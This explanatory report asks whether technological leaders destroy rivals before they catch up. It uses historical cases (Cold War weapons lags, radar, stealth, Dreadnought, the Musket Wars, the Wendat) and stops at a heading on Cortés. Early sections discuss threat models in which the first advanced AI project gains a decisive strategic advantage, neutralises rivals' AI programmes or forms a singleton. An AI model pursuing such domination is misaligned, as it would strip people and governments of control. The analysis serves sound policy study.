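# Do leaders in technological races destroy or shut out their rivals before they catch up?

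## What would a leader need in order to end a race?

In a technological race, two or more states, companies or other groups try to be the first to develop a technology or a better version of it. The followers usually get there later, but sometimes a leader has used its head start to destroy them or shut them out. How often this happens and what makes it possible are old questions in the history of war and business. They have become current because a number of researchers and company heads expect that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do this to everyone else.

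The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts, but the Soviet Union still built one. In the sixteenth century, Spanish expeditions under Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, each with a few hundred Spaniards and a great many local allies, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. An atomic bomb is far more destructive than any weapon the Spanish had, so the power of the weapon alone cannot explain why the Spanish ended the contest and the United States did not.

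### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for what such a leader has is a "decisive strategic advantage". It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" great enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz quotes this definition in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis and points out that people who urge the United States to race for AI seldom use the term, though they use phrases with much the same meaning, such as "robust military superiority".

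The definition depends on the strength of the opposition. According to an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. World domination also requires more than ending a race does. A leader that wants only to remain the sole owner of one technology can leave its rivals their governments, their land and most of their industry. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test closer to this, in which the leader must have the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development. For companies, the equivalent is keeping every rival out of the market.

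Being first, or profiting from it, is easy to confuse with having a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses cars as an example, pointing out that Karl Benz and Henry Ford both got rich and left influential companies, but Toyota and Tesla became just as important and every developed country now has cars. Benz and Ford also had what economists call a first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share a company gains by entering early. This advantage can be worth a fortune and still leave room for competitors.

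The third is temporary military superiority, which is the one most often mistaken for what a leader would need to end a race. Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States failed despite being stronger than its opponents by every measure. That is too harsh on Iraq, where the invasion overthrew the government as intended, but a state can indeed win most of the battles and still not get the political result it fought for.

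The leader's probability of winning varies from race to race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, include this variation in a formal model of states competing for a powerful and dangerous military technology. They call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance produces a larger probability of victory. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, in which the leader's victory is close to certain.

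### The five conditions

To end a race, a leader needs time, force, reach over all its rivals, the will to act, and a result that lasts. This list was made for this report, to compare wars, markets and AI on the same terms. It is not an established theory, and other writers break the question down differently.

Time comes first because a lead is perishable. What counts is the clock-time lead, meaning how long the nearest follower will take to reach the point where the leader stands now. Out of that lead the leader must pay for two things: making the technology usable in the quantity it needs, and then actually prevailing. If *L* is the lead, *D* the time to deploy and *P* the time to prevail, the condition is

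$$L > D + P$$

Suppose a country tests a new weapon when its rival is 24 months behind. It needs 10 months to build enough of the weapons and train crews. That leaves a window of 14 months, the part of the lead that remains once the weapon is usable. Winning the war takes 8 months, so the country succeeds with 6 months to spare. Now suppose spies give the rival the design and cut the lead to 16 months. The leader still has a weapon its rival lacks, but it falls 2 months short of the 18 it needs. Indecision can have the same effect. If the leader has the full 24 months but spends 7 of them debating whether to attack, it has 17 left, which is 1 month too few.

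The inequality leaves out factors that can lengthen or shorten the time the leader has to act. The follower will also need time to deploy, which gives the leader longer, unless a single working weapon is enough to deter an attack. But a cheap defence can end the leader's opportunity long before the follower has the technology itself. The leader also has to act on an estimate of *L*, since nobody knows the true figure until the follower catches up.

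To end a race by force, a leader needs a capability gap large enough to defeat the rival or exclude it. The capability gap is how much more the leader can do than the follower at a given moment, regardless of how long the follower would take to catch up. Astral Codex Ten contrasts the atomic bomb with the stealth bomber. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly worse and slightly less stealthy. When it built the atomic bomb, they had only ordinary bombs, because there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. The atomic bomb was a threshold technology, which a country either has or lacks, while the stealth bomber was a graded one, which rivals can have in slightly worse versions. A two-year lead in a graded technology may be worth very little on the battlefield.

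*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might be decisive against rivals who have only today's systems, but not against rivals whose systems are only slightly behind. A forecast that compares the leader's future technology with the rival's present technology therefore overstates the leader's advantage. The rival's older weapons matter too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon contends that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal.

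A leader needs reach, meaning an advantage that works against every rival and against the coalitions they form. Even with enough time and force to beat its nearest rival, it can lose to the rest. Napoleon defeated Austria in 1805 and Prussia in 1806, but in 1813 and 1814 both of them, together with Russia, Britain and others, defeated him. His advantage lay more in organisation and generalship than in technology, but a technological leader needs reach too. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes the view that leaders will nearly always lack this reach because technology grows continuously and spreads by trade and theft, other projects are always only slightly weaker than the leader, and coalitions will balance against whoever is in front. That view is too confident about coalitions, since the second to tenth strongest states in the world could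 often have overpowered the strongest by acting together, and mostly they have not tried.

A company would also have to overcome governments. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made this point in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 reading-group post by KatjaGrace. He thought a state was much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's productive assets than the firm was to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

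Writers on the subject treat a leader's willingness to act less consistently than any other condition. Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale combines the two, arguing that an option the leader would never take, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage. His example is a biological weapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might accept that outcome and a democratic government would not, so the same weapon is decisive for the group and useless to the government. The point is fair, but this report keeps the two conditions separate because combining them would hide whether the United States was unable or unwilling to stop the Soviet bomb during its atomic monopoly.

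A leader may not need the will to fight in order to end a race. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a leader can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret, such as a hidden swarm of drones. A leader with the first kind may get its way by threat alone, or by a treaty it has the power to enforce, but a leader with the second kind has to use it to gain anything, which requires much more will.

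To end a race permanently, a leader must keep its rivals out after defeating them. The United States drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in 2001, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Bostrom describes what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can block any threat to its supremacy. He suggests that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to keep others from catching up, especially in the fields on which its security depends. This requires the leader to watch and restrain its rivals for as long as they might try again.

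Critics of the AI race think its advocates take this last condition for granted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the premise the "Durable Lead Assumption". Those who hold it point to the cost of data centres, export controls on advanced chips, and the expense of switching from one company's AI platform to another's. All three can slow a follower, but none by itself turns a lead in speed into a permanent position. The paper objects that advocates assume the lead will become permanent.

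The five conditions are linked. If they were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in three. But greater force shortens the time needed to prevail and reduces the losses from acting, which makes a leader more willing to act. Dialogue Review, summarising Bostrom, describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country at the click of a switch, without killing anyone or damaging a building. The moral and political objections to bombing Soviet cities in the 1940s would apply much less to that. A sufficiently extreme advantage in force could therefore satisfy most of the other conditions too, and much of the disagreement about AI is over whether anyone will have one.

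### Sometimes can, usually can, usually do

People who say that technological leaders crush their rivals may mean that leaders sometimes can, usually can, or usually do. One well-documented case is enough to show that they sometimes can. Showing that they usually can requires finding that most leaders in a fair sample had the time, force, reach and means of keeping rivals out. Showing that they usually do requires finding that most of them also chose to act.

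The claim that leaders usually do destroy their rivals is the strongest of the three, and also the easiest to check. The claim that they usually can is harder to check. A leader that destroyed its rivals was clearly able to, but when a leader held back, researchers have to judge from plans, stockpiles and estimates whether an attack would have succeeded.

In his text published by AI Impacts, Kokotajlo sees at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chooses to, even if progress resembles a much faster Industrial Revolution. He leaves open whether the project would use that ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger expectation, the "dominance doctrine", which has three steps. First, AI that automates AI research gives the leader a lead that nobody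 can close. Second, the leader uses this lead to develop weapons that give it a decisive advantage. Third, it can then neutralise its opponents, by threat or by force, and stop their AI programmes for good. Someone could accept the first step but doubt the second, or accept both but doubt that any government would take the third.

Mateusz similarly separates what is possible from what is practicable. One thesis is that some AI technology could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage. Another is that the United States can obtain it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. The first thesis gives little support to the second. He complains that the debate usually assumes both and goes straight to whether America should race.

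### Which races count

Any claim about what leaders usually do depends on which races are counted. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, one commenter offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a decisive strategic advantage and added that, since it "happened at least twice", it was no fluke. Others replied that disease, hostage-taking and local rebels accounted for much of the Spaniards' success. Two successes show that such conquests are possible, but estimating how often they happen also requires counting the well-armed expeditions that failed or settled down to trade.

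Leads that came to nothing are harder to find, because people write about them less often than about conquests. If ten of a hundred technological leads ended with the leader destroying its rival, and historians described all ten of these but only ten of the other ninety, their readers would conclude that leaders destroy their rivals half the time instead of one time in ten. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that people remember the atomic bomb as a race because it was all or nothing, whereas electricity, cars and computers spread to every developed country without a lasting winner. But that list is also selective, because it includes only technologies that became universal and so excludes any that the first owner managed to keep to itself.

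The record also undercounts successes, because a follower destroyed early enough leaves little trace of having competed. A small kingdom overrun before it could buy guns, or a start-up bought by a larger company before it had a product to sell, may never be counted as a competitor in a race.

People who agree on a list of cases can still disagree about whether each one was a race and who the rival was. Astral Codex Ten doubts that British radar was a race in the sense that the Axis powers knew about it and competed to get it first. The same essay counts the American atomic bomb as a victory, since a brief period of dominance was enough to win the Second World War. That reading is defensible if the rival was Japan, but the United States had the same lead over the Soviet Union, which caught up in four years.

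## How long have leads in important technologies lasted?

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, a fairly long lag by Cold War standards. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gives very approximate lags between the first and second countries to have each of six technologies that the two superpowers valued for military reasons or for prestige.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
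|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

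The mean lag is just under 26 months and the median is 20, but none of the six lags was about two years. The follower caught up within four months in three of the races and needed three years or more in the other three. Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically significant technology projects. A few years might be enough to build a new weapon in quantity and win a war with it, but a few months rarely would be.

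The figures depend heavily on what counts as catching up, and Bostrom admits that the gaps are often "somewhat arbitrary". The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and one that got most of its power from fusion in November 1955. Bostrom counts the later Soviet test, which gives a lag of 36 months. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis for the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, counts the earlier one, which gives nine. That change alone would cut the median of Bostrom's six lags from 20 months to six and a half. The lag in human spaceflight also depends on which flight is counted. Alan Shepard flew a month after Yuri Gagarin but, unlike him, did not orbit the Earth. John Glenn, the first American to do so, flew ten months after Gagarin.

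The choice of races matters even more. In all six, both competitors were superpowers willing to spend enormous sums, and four of the six technologies depended on large rockets, so the races are hardly six independent tests. The table also includes only races that both countries finished. It omits landing people on the Moon, which the United States did in 1969 and the Soviet Union never did. Leaving out such cases makes leads look shorter than they were.

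The lag to the second country understates how far behind the other countries were. The United States tested a fission bomb four years before the Soviet Union, its strongest rival, but its lead over nearly every other country lasted decades. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974, and most countries have never built one.

Leads used to last much longer. According to Bostrom, China kept a monopoly on silk production for more than two thousand years, partly by making it a capital crime to reveal the technique or take silkworms or their eggs abroad. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, and Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century. Bostrom thinks such gaps have narrowed as knowledge travels faster. But some modern leads are missing from the record because they were kept secret. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers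 worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, and the public learned of the British work only later.

### Radar, the atomic bomb and stealth

Brow wrote his thesis while the Pentagon was planning to spend at least $18 billion over five years on a new technological edge, and he compared three past cases to learn how long such an edge would last. By his estimate, Britain led Germany in early-warning radar for about nine months. The United States held its atomic monopoly for four years and led in stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect, for nearly twenty.

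Radar is an odd case because Germany had better sets than Britain when the war began. Its Freya sets, ready by 1938, worked at shorter wavelengths than the British Chain Home stations and were more accurate. Germany was also the stronger power. Brow gives Germany 0.171 and Britain 0.094 in 1940 on an index that combines a country's shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, steel, energy and population. But Britain had one clear purpose, to stop bombers. It linked its stations to control rooms that sent fighters up when a raid was coming, so pilots did not have to patrol around the clock. German units mostly relied on their own radars, without central control.

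German listeners picked up Chain Home's 12-metre signals, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that anyone would use so long a wavelength for radar. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship. Brow's figure of nine months is generous, since historians usually date the Battle of Britain from July to October 1940. He also calls the advantage more strategic than technological.

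Stealth lasted longest, partly because most aircraft designers thought it was not worth attempting. The distance *R* at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section *σ*, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves:

$$R \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only about 16 per cent. Cutting that range to a tenth requires a ten-thousandfold reduction in cross-section. In 1974 engineers at Skunk Works, the advanced-projects division of the American company Lockheed, began to get very large reductions by building aircraft out of flat, angled surfaces. They drew on a paper by a Soviet physicist, which American intelligence had translated in 1971. The Soviet Union had the theory too, but it put its money into air defence.

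From 1976 the United States concealed the existence of its stealth aircraft programme. Alan Brown, a Lockheed engineer, explained that secrecy also kept an adversary from learning that someone had solved the problem of stealth. In the 1991 Gulf War the F-117 stealth aircraft made up 2.5 per cent of the attacking force and struck 31 per cent of the first day's targets.

Brow's estimate of twenty years is less solid than it looks. He counts from the mid-1980s, when American intelligence was confident that the Soviet programme was far behind, to 2002. His main reason for choosing 2002 is that an American think tank then published its first papers on the layered defences that China and Russia were building to keep US forces away. Those papers are better evidence of when analysts became interested in the defences than of when the United States lost its advantage. For much of the period, the advantage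 was also over Iraq and Serbia rather than the Soviet Union, the rival stealth was meant for. The United States never tried stealth against the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991.

The lead was even longer if measured until a second country had the technology, as in Bostrom's table. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than thirty years after the F-117. Adding this case to Bostrom's six would raise the mean lag from about two years to more than six.

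Brow thinks advantages depend most on building the technology into a strategy and on an unstable political situation, where rivals are distracted, divided or much weaker. He treats scientific and industrial strength as a precondition and thinks secrecy adds only a little time. Three cases are too few to establish that ranking, and the evidence doesn't all fit it. Secrecy seems to have mattered a great deal for stealth. The atomic lead lasted four years in what he describes as a stable contest between two powers, while the radar lead lasted nine months in an unstable one.

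### Why some technologies spread slowly

The political scientist Michael Horowitz attributes the difference to what countries need in order to adopt an innovation. In his adoption-capacity theory, as Brow summarises it, they need money and the ability to reorganise their forces. Horowitz calls the first requirement financial intensity and the second organisational capital. A cheap innovation that fits existing forces should spread quickly once someone has demonstrated it. Only rich countries can adopt an expensive one. If an innovation requires armed forces to change their structure and habits, some countries that could easily afford it will fail to adopt it.

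Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive, but armed forces need little reorganisation to adopt them, and a government can even keep them outside the normal military command. A state as large as the Soviet Union could therefore get them once its leader had decided to pay. Germany in 1940, by contrast, could afford radar and had good sets but did not reorganise its air defences around them.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that latecomers can no longer close a military gap quickly and cheaply by copying what others have paid to develop, because weapons have become exponentially more complex. They reject the common assumption that latecomers enjoy this "advantage of backwardness". Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's best, but China in 2019 was struggling to make jet fighters that rivalled American ones.

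Small faults matter more in such machines. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. The knowledge of how to avoid such failures is largely tacit. Engineers and technicians acquire it by practice and cannot fully write it down. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis cite the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge that cannot be written down can hardly be stolen.

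Horowitz and the Gillis disagree about how quickly a rich, determined and well-organised follower can catch up. Horowitz's theory implies that such a country should do so fairly soon after the demonstration. The Gillis' account implies that it may remain behind for decades, because it can neither buy nor steal the experience. In *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), published in the journal *International Security*, they directly debated how far rising powers can imitate military technology.

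China's fighters are the obvious test, and the long delay supports the Gillis' argument, since China had money, a strong motive and a large espionage effort. But the barrier was not permanent, because China now builds the J-20 in quantity and with Chinese engines. Horowitz could also count the decades of learning as part of what adoption requires, although a theory that explains every delay this way is hard to prove wrong.

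Legal restrictions, as well as complexity, are a barrier to copying weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a response to the Gillis, points to export controls, intellectual property law and treaties against the spread of weapons. Governments would hardly need such treaties if the weapons were too difficult to copy. The response also faults the Gillis for saying little about the arms trade, through which a country can get weapons it could not make.

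Bostrom's view that lags have been shrinking and the Gillis' view that imitation has become harder can both be right about different technologies. News that something is possible, and the science behind it, now reach other countries almost at once, but learning to manufacture the hardest products takes longer. Bostrom himself allows that a follower can fall too far behind to benefit from the leader's progress, which he compares to a racing cyclist dropping too far back to be sheltered by the riders ahead.

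### HMS Dreadnought

The battleship race before the First World War shows what can happen when a leader introduces a technology that its rivals can copy. In 1905 Britain had the largest navy in the world, and its policy since 1889 had been to keep at least as many battleships as the next two navies combined. A typical battleship carried four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the fleet in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side, as many as two older ships together. Its steam turbines also made it about three knots faster than older ships.

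*Dreadnought* made every earlier battleship second-rate, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. Suppose a leader has 40 battleships and its rival has 20, and the rival builds two more each year than the leader does. The rival will catch up in ten years. If a new type makes all 60 ships worthless and the leader has the only example, the rival is just one ship behind. Once it has learned to build the new type, it can catch up in six months.

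Germany commissioned its first comparable battleship, *Nassau*, in October 1909, just under three years after Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*. By then Britain had completed only three more dreadnoughts and three battlecruisers, which were faster and had similar guns but thinner armour. Britain had spent most of its lead building these first few ships.

Waiting to build *Dreadnought* would not have preserved the British navy's advantage, though British critics had a point when they complained at the time that the navy had thrown it away. The US Congress had authorised two battleships with the same kind of armament in March 1905, months before work on *Dreadnought* began, and Japan was designing one too. If the old fleet was going to lose its value anyway, Britain did better to move first, because its shipyards were faster than anyone else's and had built *Dreadnought* in about 14 months.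 Britain's lead in design lasted less than three years, but it could build ships faster than its rivals throughout the race and still had many more dreadnoughts than Germany in August 1914.

### Britain's bans on exporting machinery and skill

Britain had tried much harder to keep the technology of its Industrial Revolution at home. In 1718 Parliament made it illegal to recruit skilled craftsmen to work abroad, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery and many other industrial tools. A 1774 act banned the export of tools used in the cotton industry, just as that industry was becoming the most advanced in the world.

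Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. By 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann was running a copy near Düsseldorf. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed at another Derbyshire mill, left for the United States in 1789, reportedly dressed as a farm worker. Working from memory, he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Parliament lifted its restrictions on the emigration of skilled workers in 1824. It loosened those on machinery exports in 1825 and abolished them in 1843.

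The bans had to cover thousands of workers, any of whom might know enough for a foreigner to pay them, and customs officers could not inspect what they knew. This complicates the idea that tacit knowledge protects a leader, because Slater could emigrate with experience that a spy could not have stolen from documents. British machine makers also wanted to sell abroad, so part of British industry opposed the policy. China's silk producers were in a stronger position because a foreigner who learned the method still needed live silkworms or eggs, and the nearest rich customers were very far away.

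The German and American mills came 13 and 19 years after Arkwright's, longer lags than any in Bostrom's table. It is unclear how much of that delay the bans caused, because foreign manufacturers also had less experience of the trade and, in many places, more expensive fuel. Britain grew very rich during its lead but did not stop other countries from industrialising.

### Do only threshold technologies have winners?

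The histories of cotton machinery and battleships fit an argument by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He thinks only threshold technologies, such as the atomic bomb, produce a winner, because when a technology improves gradually, a follower can "just steal the tech and catch up".

Several threshold technologies, which a country either has or lacks, had no lasting winner. The Soviet Union's lead in satellites lasted four months and gave it no means of stopping the American programme. The atomic bomb gave the United States far more force than a satellite could, but the Soviet Union still built its own. Crossing a threshold first may greatly increase what a leader can do, but it does not slow the follower down. Some thresholds have a halfway stage. The Soviet bomb of 1953 could destroy a city, though by Bostrom's standard it was not yet a true hydrogen bomb. It yielded about 400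 kilotons, compared with about ten megatons for the American device of 1952.

Alexander treats the stealth bomber as a graded technology, but the 1991 Gulf War is evidence against this. No other country had a stealth combat aircraft in service then, and Iraq had almost no defense against the F-117. Alexander could fairly reply that beating Iraq is much easier than beating a superpower, and that Serbia shot down an F-117 in 1999.

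His distinction also treats the threshold as a property of the technology, when it often depends on the opponent's defences. For example, radar stations might stand in a line, 150 kilometres apart, each able to detect an ordinary aircraft at 200 kilometres. Cutting the aircraft's radar cross-section to a tenth of its original size reduces the detection range to about 112 kilometres, which gains the attacker very little because the stations still cover the whole line. Cutting it to a thousandth reduces the range to about 36 kilometres and leaves a gap nearly 80 kilometres wide between each pair of stations. The cross-section can take any value in between, but at some point the defender's line stops working.

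A narrower version of Alexander's claim still holds. A lead of a year or two in a technology that improves by degrees seldom matters much against a rival of similar strength, because it seldom takes the leader past a point like that. A lead of decades may, as may a much shorter one if the technology improves fast enough. Alexander makes such an exception for AI that improves itself, though he doubts this will happen while computing power so often limits progress.

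His advice to steal the technology and catch up works better for some technologies than others. It worked for cotton spinning, but China spent decades learning to build engines for its fighters. AI may be more like cotton spinning, at least for a thief who already has the computers to run it. As Bostrom notes, an AI system is software that someone could carry out of the building on a portable memory device.

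## When have better-armed powers destroyed their rivals?

The two closest historical matches to a leader destroying its rivals before they catch up are the Musket Wars in New Zealand in the 1820s and the war in which the Haudenosaunee broke up the Wendat confederacy near the Great Lakes in 1648–50. In New Zealand, followers could buy muskets from the same European ships that had armed the leader, but the leader got its guns several years earlier and used them against its rivals. The Spanish conquests in the Americas and the Gulf War of 1991 involved much larger gaps in technology, but the losers were hardly competing to close them.

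### New Zealand's Musket Wars

Māori groups had long fought one another hand to hand, with clubs of wood and stone. Ngāpuhi, a tribe from the far north, took a few muskets into battle at Moremonui in 1807 or 1808 and lost to Ngāti Whātua, who had none. *The Musket Wars*, a programme by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, describes how the Ngāti Whātua leader made his men drop to the ground as Ngāpuhi fired. They charged before Ngāpuhi could reload. Hongi Hika, who fought for Ngāpuhi, hid in a swamp and survived, but two of his brothers died. He concluded that muskets would work if Ngāpuhi had enough of them.

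Ngāpuhi got ahead mainly because of where they lived. Their territory included the Bay of Islands, the most popular port in the country for European ships. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) credits this with giving them a near monopoly of the gun trade. Hongi also protected a Christian mission. The missionaries refused to sell him guns, but their presence attracted ships whose crews would. Muskets were very expensive at first. In 1820 one cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs (Keane, *Musket wars*). British naval observers estimated that year that Ngāpuhi had just 500 muskets (Bentley, 1997, *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*). Hongi got about 300 more in 1821, when he stopped in Sydney on his way home and traded most of the presents he had received in England.

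Ngāpuhi used their victories to get more guns. A war party that Hongi led south in 1818 destroyed 50 villages and took some 2,000 captives, whom he put to work preparing flax to trade for muskets, according to *Hongi Hika*, an article on the New Zealand government site NZHistory. He took another 2,000 captives in 1821. The flax and potatoes that captives produced were traded for more muskets, which made it easier to take more captives. For a few years this cycle widened Ngāpuhi's lead.

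The bloodiest battle came in 1822, when about 3,000 Ngāpuhi attacked Mātakitaki, a fortified settlement where at least 5,000 people of the Waikato tribes had taken refuge. The defenders struck first and captured 90 muskets. According to NZHistory's *musket wars*, when they fired these, their own people thought Ngāpuhi had broken in. Hundreds suffocated in a ditch as they tried to escape, and perhaps 1,500 Waikato people died. Panic caused many of these deaths, and an advantage that depends on panic fades as people get used to the weapon, even if they never obtain it themselves.

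Ngāpuhi's rivals did obtain guns. Bentley reports a missionary's estimate that by 1826 there were many thousands of guns in the Bay of Islands and at Thames, an area Hongi had attacked a few years before. Other tribes also rebuilt their forts with a light outer fence to slow a charge, a stronger inner fence, and a trench behind it from which defenders could shoot. Some defenders hung up bundles of green flax to slow the musket balls. Ngāpuhi's guns gave them a large advantage for about eight years, counting from Hongi's raid of 1818. That was ample time for campaigns that each lasted a season or so.

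Campaigning also strained Ngāpuhi. NZHistory contrasts the 3,000 men who went to Rotorua in 1823 with the 350 in Hongi's war party of 1825, and explains that Ngāpuhi also needed their warriors to farm and fish. The 350 won their battle against Ngāti Whātua, so the smaller number is not clear evidence of decline. But Hongi died of a musket wound in 1828, and nobody after him could raise armies as large as his.

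Hongi seldom tried to hold the land of the people he defeated. According to RNZ, this was because he fought for *utu* (repayment for past wrongs) and *mana* (prestige). After Mātakitaki he released several high-ranking captives, and his niece married the brother of the Waikato leader, Te Wherowhero. Six years later Te Wherowhero was leading successful raids northwards, and in 1832 Waikato drove back a Ngāpuhi invasion. Hongi had the force to beat Waikato in 1822, but he did not try to stop them from rearming. He could hardly have done so, because he did not control the suppliers. Hepburn-Roper counts more than 18,000 muskets exported to New Zealand in the 1830s, about one for every six Māori.

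Keane puts the deaths from the wars at around 20,000, including indirect ones, but adds that nobody knows the true number. Other estimates run from 20,000 to 30,000. One goes as high as 80,000, which is hard to believe because the population was about 100,000 and still numbered in the tens of thousands in 1840. All these totals include deaths from disease and from wars between other tribes. Ngāpuhi killed only some of the 20,000, and some of those deaths came after it had lost its lead.

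Historians disagree about how much the muskets mattered. According to NZHistory, Angela Ballara argues that the wars grew out of custom and old grievances and would have happened without muskets, which only made them more destructive. She and James Belich both think potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did. Custom required men to grow the traditional sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow ordinary potatoes, which freed men to fight and fed war parties on long journeys. Paul D'Arcy, quoted by RNZ, points to cases all over the Pacific in which warriors overcame musketeers by rushing them as they reloaded.

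These arguments better explain why Māori fought so often and so far from home than who won. Ngāpuhi beat nearly everyone when they had most of the guns, and stopped winning easily once others had them too. Belich himself dates the end of the wars to when everyone had both muskets and potatoes.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, who were not in the race, suffered the most complete destruction of the period. They had renounced war. In 1835 two tribes from Taranaki, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to the islands, about 800 kilometres to the east, where they killed a few hundred Moriori and enslaved the rest.

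### The Haudenosaunee and the Wendat

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, were a league of five nations in what is now New York State. The Wendat, or Huron, were a confederacy of farmers and traders near Georgian Bay in Ontario. Both wanted guns, as well as furs to sell to Europeans.

Dutch traders on the Hudson River sold muskets to the Mohawk, the easternmost Haudenosaunee nation, from about 1640, for up to 20 beaver skins each. The French, who traded with the Wendat, would sell guns only to men who had converted to Christianity. In his history of the Wendat, *The Children of Aataentsic* (1976), Bruce Trigger estimated that by 1648 the Haudenosaunee had more than 500 guns and the Wendat probably no more than 120. The Wendat already knew how to use guns but were a few years behind in acquiring them, mainly because of French policy.

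In July 1648 a Haudenosaunee force destroyed Teanaostaiaé, one of the largest Wendat towns, and killed or captured about 700 people. In March 1649 about a thousand warriors, who had spent the winter in the woods nearby, entered the town of Taenhatentaron before dawn. They killed or captured nearly all of its roughly 400 inhabitants and lost about ten men. A smaller Wendat settlement close by resisted much harder, and the Haudenosaunee lost perhaps 100 men in all before they went home.

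Most of the Wendat survived these raids, but they burned their own remaining villages and scattered. Several thousand fled to an island in Georgian Bay, where many starved the following winter. About 300 moved to Quebec in 1650. Others joined the Haudenosaunee, some as captives and some by choice. Within two years of the first attack, the confederacy no longer existed in its homeland. In *Dispersed but Not Destroyed* (2013), Kathryn Magee Labelle objects to calling this destruction, since Wendat communities survived elsewhere and still exist. She is right that the people survived, but the Wendat were no longer a military and trading power near Georgian Bay.

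Scholars disagree about how much of this was due to guns. In *A Most Pernicious Thing* (1994), Brian Given compared seventeenth-century muskets with bows and concluded that muskets were slower and less accurate and gave little military advantage. In *Thundersticks* (2016), David Silverman argues that guns transformed Indigenous warfare and that the nations with the best supplies used them to overwhelm their neighbours. Given's view doesn't easily explain why people who fought for a living kept paying 20 beaver skins for a musket. Musket balls also went through the wooden armour that had stopped many arrows. But guns had little to do with the capture of Taenhatentaron, where the attackers surprised a sleeping town. Teanaostaiaé was also easier to take because many of its men were away.

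Epidemics had killed about half the Wendat between 1634 and 1640. They also hit the Haudenosaunee badly, so disease alone cannot explain why one side beat the other, though it may explain why the Haudenosaunee took so many captives. Daniel Richter has argued that they fought largely to replace their dead by adopting prisoners. The older view, from George Hunt's *The Wars of the Iroquois* (1940), is that they fought to control the fur trade. The Wendat were also divided between Christian converts and those who wanted to break with the French, and the French rule on guns made that division worse.

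The Haudenosaunee then dispersed several other nations that had few guns, including the Petun, the Neutral and the Erie. They did much worse against the Susquehannock to the south, who had their own European suppliers. When about 800 Haudenosaunee attacked the main Susquehannock town in 1663, they found it defended with cannon and had to retreat. Guns therefore seem to have mattered, but more as one of several advantages than as the cause of the Wendat defeat.

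### Cortés and Pizarro

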